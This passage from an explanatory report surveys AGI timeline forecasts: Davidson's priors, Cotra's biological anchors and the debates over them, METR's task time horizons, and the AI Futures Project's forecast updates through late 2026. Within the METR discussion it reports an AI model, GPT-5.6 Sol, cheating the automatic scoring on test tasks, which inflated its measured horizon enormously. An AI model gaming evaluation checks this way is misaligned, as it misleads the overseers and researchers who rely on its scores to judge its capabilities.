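A late start means 2000 in the first two rows, but in the compute row it means the point at which training runs reached a brain-based threshold. The central and high figures in the compute row already give such a start half the weight. Hanson, another of the reviewers, began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions up front with papers that scatter them throughout. Scattered assumptions are a problem in the compute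 row, where a reader who misses a footnote will attribute to computing power an increase that comes partly from the start date.

To combine the rows, Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each definition and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then used Bayes' theorem to shift weight away from the versions that had made AGI likely by 2020, which gave his central estimate of 8%. The 1% estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out compute and gives 20% of the initial weight to AGI being impossible. The 18% estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates, and training runs costing up to $100 billion.

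Davidson's central estimate is a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. Epoch AI reads Davidson's curve as giving about an 11% chance by 2050, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2047.

### The same formula at the end of 2026

Six more years have now passed without AGI. That is almost no evidence about whether Davidson's inputs were right, because with *X* at 300 the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 was only 1.6%. Even under Laplace's rule it was only 8%.

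The next table applies the formula to the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The figures are this report's own calculations, not Davidson's. The table uses three start dates: 1956; 2012, when a deep network's win in an image-recognition contest brought deep learning into the mainstream; and 2017, when the transformer was introduced.

| First-trial probability | Trials a year | From 1956 | From 2012 | From 2017 |
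|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1/300 | 1 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 1 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| 1/50 | 1 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| 1/100 | 3.5 | 9.2% | 19.1% | 21.1% |

At Davidson's central value, counting only the transformer era adds half a percentage point to the forecast. Keeping the 1956 start and changing *X* from 300 to 239 would have the same effect, and that is a small change given that *X* could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 1000. But in the bottom row, where the number of researchers grows by 16% a year, the later start more than doubles the forecast.

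The later dates also break the rules of the thought experiment. People choose 2017 because transformers turned out to work, and somebody isolated since 1956 would never have heard of transformers. Davidson's own late date, 2000, doesn't have this problem. He estimates that a machine with the computing power of a brain first became affordable around then, and a person who received yearly reports on computing could have worked that out.

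Restarting the count when a new method replaces existing ones has the odd effect of raising the forecast chance of AGI. The formula includes failures but no progress, so a restart erases the failures and loses nothing. If a new method appeared tomorrow and a forecaster began again with *X* at 300, the next year's chance would rise from 1/370 to 1/300. The formula leaves out the wait for the new method to appear, which is most of what a forecaster must estimate if they think existing methods can't reach human level.

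### Steps and missing pieces

Davidson's simple model treats AI research as a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. He agrees that this is unrealistic, since later work depended on earlier work and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. He suggests a later start date as a partial remedy. He also built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, either in any order or one after another. These versions make success very unlikely in the early decades, but after about 50 years their results are within a factor of two of the simple model's. When he held the chance of AGI in the first hundred years fixed, requiring two achievements instead of one raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9%.

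The forecasts stay close because the isolated person doesn't know how many achievements remain, and it could be only one. A sceptic who claims to know that several are missing gets a much lower probability. In Davidson's example, which uses Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is still missing after 64 years. If three independent achievements are missing, the chance is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%.

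Many doubters of existing methods argue in a similar way. The AAAI panel, for example, named three things that current systems lacked. But the 0.8% figure depends on two further assumptions. The first is that solving one problem tells researchers nothing about the others, so that even solving 997 problems out of 1,000 would give no reason for hope about the last three. Davidson calls this assumption aggressive. The second is that researchers have been failing at all three problems since 1956. If they had been trying for only five years, the same formula would give each problem a 73% chance of being solved within 16 years, and all three together a 38% chance. The start date matters this much because the first-trial probability is so high.

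One of the academic reviewers wanted more attention to sequences of breakthroughs, because each breakthrough would change the odds of the others. Political events could change them too, such as a government turning against AI research or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to AGI. The reviewer also objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability, since we would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to a coin we know nothing about.

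Davidson replied with a small example to show that the difference can affect decisions. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally credible forecasts. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so someone who wants to minimise the worst regret does invest.

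### What the isolated forecaster doesn't know

Davidson deliberately excludes what AI systems can do, researchers' opinions, and any estimate of how far the field has come. This is the forecast's largest omission, but he meant the result as a starting point that other evidence would move up or down.

In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the day were clearly far from AGI. He corrected for this by assuming that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, which cut his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Assuming the same through 2028 cut it to about 4%. His model therefore gives a little over 4% at the end of 2026, if the number of researchers and the amount of computing have grown as he projected.

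The evidence that this forecast excludes now suggests a higher chance of AGI. The isolated forecaster would not know that AI systems hold fluent conversations, and could not tell 2026 from a year in which AI research had achieved nothing. LEAP's median expert, who knows about this progress, gave AGI about a 20% chance before 2039. AI may also speed up AI research, a possibility Davidson modelled in later work.

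Expert opinion and recent achievements can move the forecast far from 4%, but they can't show whether 4% was a sensible starting point. To check that, Davidson proposed listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and seeing whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated.

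## Cotra's forecast from the computing power of the brain

Davidson's isolated forecaster counts failures but doesn't know how much work remains. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate that. She assumed that existing methods would produce human-level AI once a training run was large enough. She used the human brain to estimate how large the run would have to be, and economic trends to estimate when somebody could pay for it.

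Cotra's forecast is for "transformative" AI, a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do that while falling short of people at some tasks, but most people in the debate treat her target as AGI. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

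### Six estimates of the training needed

Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report lists six "biological anchors", which are estimates of how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

| Anchor | What it measures | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
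| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with a brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network on tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network on tasks of weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
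| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | higher | 10% |

Cotra set the lifetime figure well above the 10^24 operations that a brain may perform in thirty years, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. Using 10^24 would also have implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft II, had already used enough computing power to be transformative. For the evolution figure, Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, with the processing power of a nematode worm on average.

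The three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, estimate how much computation it would take to train a network as capable as a brain. They don't correspond to any biological process. Cotra first assumed that the network uses as many operations as a brain does to process the data a person handles in a second, which for text is three or four words. She used existing networks to estimate how many parameters (adjustable weights) it would have and how many training examples it would need. She then multiplied by the "effective horizon length", the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. That might be one sentence when a model answers a true-or-false question about the sentence, but it could be years of data for a task whose results take years to appear.

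Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and the forecast's best-known critic, gives its figures in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as about 10^16 operations a second and 10^13 training updates. The total is 10^29 operations if the horizon is one second, and 3 × 10^33 if it is 30,000 seconds (about eight hours), which is a tenth of Cotra's median for the medium anchor. The horizon could be anything from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), so it can change the answer by a factor of a billion. Cotra named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

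Cotra gave a 10% chance that every anchor is far too low. In the formula for combining the two routes to AGI, this puts *s*, the chance that existing methods suffice, at roughly 90%.

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025. She also expected prices to level off after falling a millionfold, and spending on a single run never to exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

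The trends are usually combined into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Cotra's rates after 2025 make it grow by about 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.4, or 2.5 times a year. At that pace, the 10^11-fold increase from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor takes about 28 years, until 2048. This estimate leaves out her limits, which delay the date, and the burst of spending she expected before 2025, which brings it forward, but it helps explain a median near 2050.

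The full calculation gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought the early figures were too high, because data, testing or regulation could hold a project back even with enough computing power. She thought the later figures were too low, because by then somebody would probably have found another way to build it.

### What the brain can and can't tell a forecaster

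Yudkowsky wrote his objection as a dialogue that opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second and expected strong AI to arrive when supercomputers reached that speed, which he projected would happen by about 2010. Supercomputers were that fast by then, but strong AI had not arrived.

According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first. The brain indicates how much computing power a mind needed when natural selection designed it, but engineers will use a different design process. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, Yudkowsky notes, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks the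 comparison of computing power looks more reasonable only because we know less about how brains use computing power and how the first AGI would.

He also argued that researchers look for the cheapest and quickest methods. If scaling up the methods of 2020 would take until 2050, they have thirty years to find something better, and they will probably use that instead. The forecast date would then be too late, even if the estimate of what the 2020 methods require were correct.

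Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing power needed would halve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky doubted that this could represent a change of method. The same rate, projected backwards, implies that researchers using only 2006 techniques could have matched any deep learning result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power. But in 2006 deep networks barely trained at all, and adding computation didn't help much.

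Two of his other points are easier to check. He cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, exactly as Cotra had done. He also guessed that if somebody scaled up the exact GPT design to the size of a brain, it would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

### An upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had never assumed AGI would come from deep learning. She argued that once the expensive known route is affordable, somebody may well have taken it "or any cheaper route". On that argument, her date is a soft upper bound, and discovering a better method would only bring AGI forward. Karnofsky made the same case to sceptics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, although he agreed with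 most of their criticisms of the method.

This defends a weaker claim than the one Cotra made. She recognised that her probabilities might be too low for this reason, but she also saw reasons they might be too high, and she treated them as a rough central estimate.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply. In the dialogue, a character called OpenPhil raises it, and he concedes part of it. If the known route might not work at all, its date isn't an upper bound, but then he also can't say that the date is predictably too late. He therefore claims that the calculation provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and separately says that he expects it before 2050.

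Karnofsky and Yudkowsky still disagree mostly about whether existing methods suffice. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design, with decades of further improvement, was a strong candidate for transformative AI, and Yudkowsky thought it would probably stall. Karnofsky added that neural networks had been serious contenders throughout the history of AI and that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. The field may have changed its methods more often before 2012 because it was making less progress. A commenter under Yudkowsky's dialogue argued that a forecast that has to concentrate on one input should probably use computing power, because it has grown by many factors of ten over the history of AI, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few.

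Karnofsky thought that past forecasts fit Platt's law only loosely. He had read Cotra's report and still put his own median forty years away. He also thought that Moravec deserved more credit. If transformative AI arrives by 2060, Moravec's 1988 prediction that it would come between 2010 and 2020 will have been much closer than the views of the many people who dismissed the idea.

### The missing factor of three

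Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's estimates of the training required but had developers reach them sooner by allowing for more spending and, above all, for AI that speeds up AI research. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. He stated that in his framework AGI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches, and that better algorithms only reduce the computation needed.

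The speed-up from AI doing research matters most in the last stretch, between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this stretch would require a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, though he found anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible. A simple calculation that assumed only human researchers gave eight years for the stretch. In his simulations, where AI did a growing share of the research, the median was three years.

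In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data from Epoch AI, and Scott Alexander applied the results to Cotra in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 implied by Cotra's later rates, probably because it includes the early burst of spending.) They expected better algorithms to contribute a factor of 1.3 a year, which leaves 2.8 for physical computing power. The measured factors were 3.0 for algorithms and 3.6 for physical computing power.

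Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI in Cotra's model at about twelve factors of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years. The middle rows of the table correct one input at a time.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to cross twelve factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 3.6 | 22 |
| Physical computing power corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
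| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the expected rate gives a forecast of 2042 and the measured rate gives 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have accounted for nine of those ten years.

Cotra had warned readers about her estimate of algorithmic progress, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because none existed yet and researchers could not optimize for it directly, as they can for a benchmark.

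That adjustment was a small part of the error. Hernandez and Brown's own rate is about 1.7 times a year, and using it would only have cut the 22 years to 18. The bigger problem was measuring progress at matching AlexNet, a seven-year-old image classifier, which was easy compared with improving the best AI systems. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

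Outside readers noticed the weakness before the results were known. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also pointed out that her forecast was too confident because she had entered key growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to arrival dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

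When Crox put the new data into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from around 2040 to around 2030. (Davidson's 2043 is the median of many runs with varied inputs, while 2040 comes from the model's original settings.) The faster growth, which was measured, accounts for only about half of that change. Crox also cut the effective compute needed to automate the whole economy from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, based on his judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

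### The argument over Alexander's defence

Alexander regards Cotra's forecast as a good model with one bad input. Computing power drove progress, as she expected, and effective compute was a useful way to measure it. He thinks the more exotic anchors did no harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and an estimate from a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date. He also thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning was basically sound. As he reads it, Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find a new paradigm first. Alexander thinks the first happened, since no new paradigm has appeared.

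Critics of this defence objected first to the evolution anchor. Nematodes account for nearly all of its computation, although what individual nematodes compute has no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved. The critics argued that a method that gives such a number 10% of the weight isn't trustworthy in the middle of its range either. They compared Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast looks sensible only because a 10% chance of the Second Coming cancels out a 10% chance of helpful aliens. Averaging estimates reduces ordinary error, but it doesn't correct an unsound method of producing them.

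That is a good reason not to be reassured by the average. But it doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong, because the growth rate, which has nothing to do with nematodes, accounts for most of the error.

The critics' second objection concerns models that reason before they answer. Alexander accepts that these models produced a jump in 2024 but thinks it was too small to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. The critics reply that it was exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky meant. They estimate that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. They conclude that much of the recent progress came from something Cotra's model doesn't measure.

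Yudkowsky's text supports the critics here. He wrote that even an improvement well within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it reduced the computation needed faster than her steady halving, and a threefold efficiency gain every year did that. His guess about GPT looks worse, since models have improved far beyond GPT-4. The guess is hard to call refuted, because nobody has scaled up the exact GPT design to the size of a brain, and developers have added much more reinforcement learning and extra computation when models answer. But both additions are now standard parts of existing methods. Researchers found ways to use less computation, as he had said they would, without a fresh start.

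Some readers suspected that Cotra had, perhaps unconsciously, settled on 2050 because it sounded respectable, and that she would have adjusted another assumption to keep that date if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander doubts this because she had produced almost the only systematic evidence on the question. But the model could produce other dates, and in 2022 Cotra moved her personal median to 2040. Epoch AI's list of her reasons includes a lower bar for what counts as transformative and more confidence in scaling deep learning.

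### Reaching an anchor

This flexibility is also part of the framework's appeal. A commenter on Cotra's announcement wrote that all forecasts of AGI should start from the framework because it assumes so little. For example, someone who thinks that data is the real obstacle can still use it by entering a higher training requirement. But the date then depends on a requirement that nobody has measured.

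The next table starts from GPT-3 in 2020 and gives the year in which effective compute reaches each anchor's median. It leaves out Cotra's limits on spending, prices and algorithms.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2044 | 2033 |
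| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

The choice between horizons matters more than Alexander suggests when he says it makes little difference over twelve factors of ten. At the growth rate Cotra and Davidson expected, the short and long horizons give forecasts nine years apart, a gap nearly as large as the whole correction for faster growth. Even at the measured rate, the forecasts are five years apart, which is a lot when the forecast is centred on the early 2030s.

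Measuring growth more accurately can't settle which row is right, because it shows when a training run will reach 10^34 operations but not whether the resulting model will match a person. Moravec's forecast also failed at the step from computing power to human-level ability. So far, developers have passed only the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave 5% of the weight. AGI has not followed, which counts against that anchor.

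If growth continued at 10.7 times a year until 2037, it would pass the median of every anchor. If AGI still hadn't arrived by then, the case for replacing existing methods would be strong. But growth may well slow before then, because spending would soon reach a limit like Cotra's 1% of GDP. If growth stopped around 2029, just after passing the genome anchor, the absence of AGI would be only weak evidence that existing methods can't reach it. Cotra originally put 70% of her weight on the possibilities that remained, which were the three higher anchors and the 10% for "none of these".

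## The AI Futures forecast from the performance of current systems

Cotra's forecast from the computing power of the brain needed an estimate of how much training a human-level system would take, which nobody could measure. Forecasters can instead start from what AI systems do today and extend the trend until the systems can do something much harder. The most detailed forecast of this kind is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. The model starts from a measurement by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

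### Timing the tasks

METR gives AI systems tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures the difficulty of each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in 50% of its attempts. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the AI, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system makes six attempts at every task. An automatic check scores them, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated the check. A proper long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics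 problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the system's horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. That is an average over tasks of very uneven difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

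In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised GPT-5's figure to 3.6 hours. The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last gives a corrected figure from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| System | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
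| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. It doubled about every 131 days (a little over four months) when counting only systems released since 2023, and about every 89 days when counting only those released since 2024.

Part of this speed-up might come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was just below this easy stretch. But progress stayed fast on the harder part of the scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was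 already past the easy stretch, and within a year Opus 4.6 reached a horizon twelve times longer, doubling about every three months.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

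### The top of the scale

In May 2026, when METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. Even for Opus 4.5, the range around the 5.3-hour estimate ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

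Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The difference is over 4.5 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

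Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, because it costs more to build longer tasks and to time people doing them. But METR extended the scale in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

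### From a horizon to a date

To turn a horizon into a date, the AI Futures Project first chooses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. It then guesses what horizon such an AI would have. The table shows how long it would take to get from a horizon of 16 hours to each of three possible values.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
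|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

Counting from May 2026, when METR set the 16-hour limit, gives dates from July 2027 to May 2031. Raising the requirement from a month to a year adds 14 months at the faster pace. Measurements can't show which row is right, because nobody has seen an AI replace a company's programmers.

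The forecast also uses an 80% success threshold instead of 50%, which lowers the starting point. METR's best result at 80% in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Reaching a working year would take 9.3 more doublings, or 37 months at four months each, so the simple extrapolation reaches that length in June 2029.

### Slower inputs, faster research and easier doublings

Extending the trend by calendar date assumes that whatever drove it will keep growing at the same rate. The AI Futures Model instead relates the horizon to effective compute and projects effective compute year by year. It can therefore include slower growth in computing power and staff as companies run into limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment.

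AI that helps with AI research, however, makes the forecast date earlier, as it did in Davidson's 2023 model. The forecast limits this effect because each further gain in efficiency is harder to find than the one before, and because even a company with unlimited programmers would need computing power to run their experiments.

Their remaining adjustment is to make each doubling faster than the last. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which it never would if doublings kept taking the same amount of time. If, for example, the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the infinite series of doublings takes 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months.

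The choice between steady and accelerating doublings can affect the forecast more than anything METR measures. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching from accelerating to steady doublings moved the forecast for automated coding from 2029 to 2034, though assuming a steady doubling every four months, the recent pace, brought it back to 2030. The evidence for this kind of acceleration is thin. For systems released up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fit much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Kokotajlo himself thinks the faster growth since 2024 more likely came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at that rate once it takes up most of their training compute.

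An AI that can automate coding is not necessarily human-level. It could write all of a company's software and still choose poor experiments, or be unable to manage a school or argue a legal case. The AI Futures Model therefore continues to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers' judgement about what to try, and then to an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This last milestone is the closest to AGI, though somewhat more demanding. The AI Futures Model describes its step from research ability to general ability as "very rough".

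### From 2027 to 2032 and back

The same group had published an earlier forecast with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of AI progress. That forecast put the "superhuman coder", a stronger version of the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. The new model put it at about 2032. With Lifland's settings the median moved five years, and the group attributes the change to four causes:

| Change | Delay |
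|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New estimates of how the horizon grows, and other settings | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Need for computing power to run experiments | about 1 year |

Most of this came from correcting the model rather than from AI systems performing worse than expected. The old version inadvertently assumed that research never gets harder. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder arrived.

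Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding. In his final forecast, he moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions.

The forecasts have moved earlier at every update since.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
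|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coding | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | mid-2028 | about 2031 |
| August 2026 | Automated coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, after METR revised its tasks and new systems kept up the fast pace. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

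By August the group had lost some confidence in the horizon as a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and forecasts based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They came to favour the uplift method. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and set the threshold for automated coding at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

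His starting value is uncertain, because a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027, so this large disagreement moves the forecast by less than two years.

The November update rests mainly on one report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times faster. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of an effect that large by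 November below 4%.

When the authors kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect that milestone in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

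The two-year delay for AI's smaller contribution, the largest item in the earlier correction, now looks too long. But the new evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and the evidence covers only one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks to further acceleration, but a bottleneck that appears only when coding is nearly automated would not be visible yet.

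Progress on benchmarks has been less dramatic. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The estimated speed-up of research, however, is five months ahead of the scenario.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can mark most of the answers. Jobs are rarely like that. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that it scored much lower when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

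In the November update, AI systems remain weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six systems tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

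Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons predicted from the same systems' scores on other benchmarks. The predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lagged the benchmark by about 20 months. That would delay the forecast but not overturn it. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will grow.

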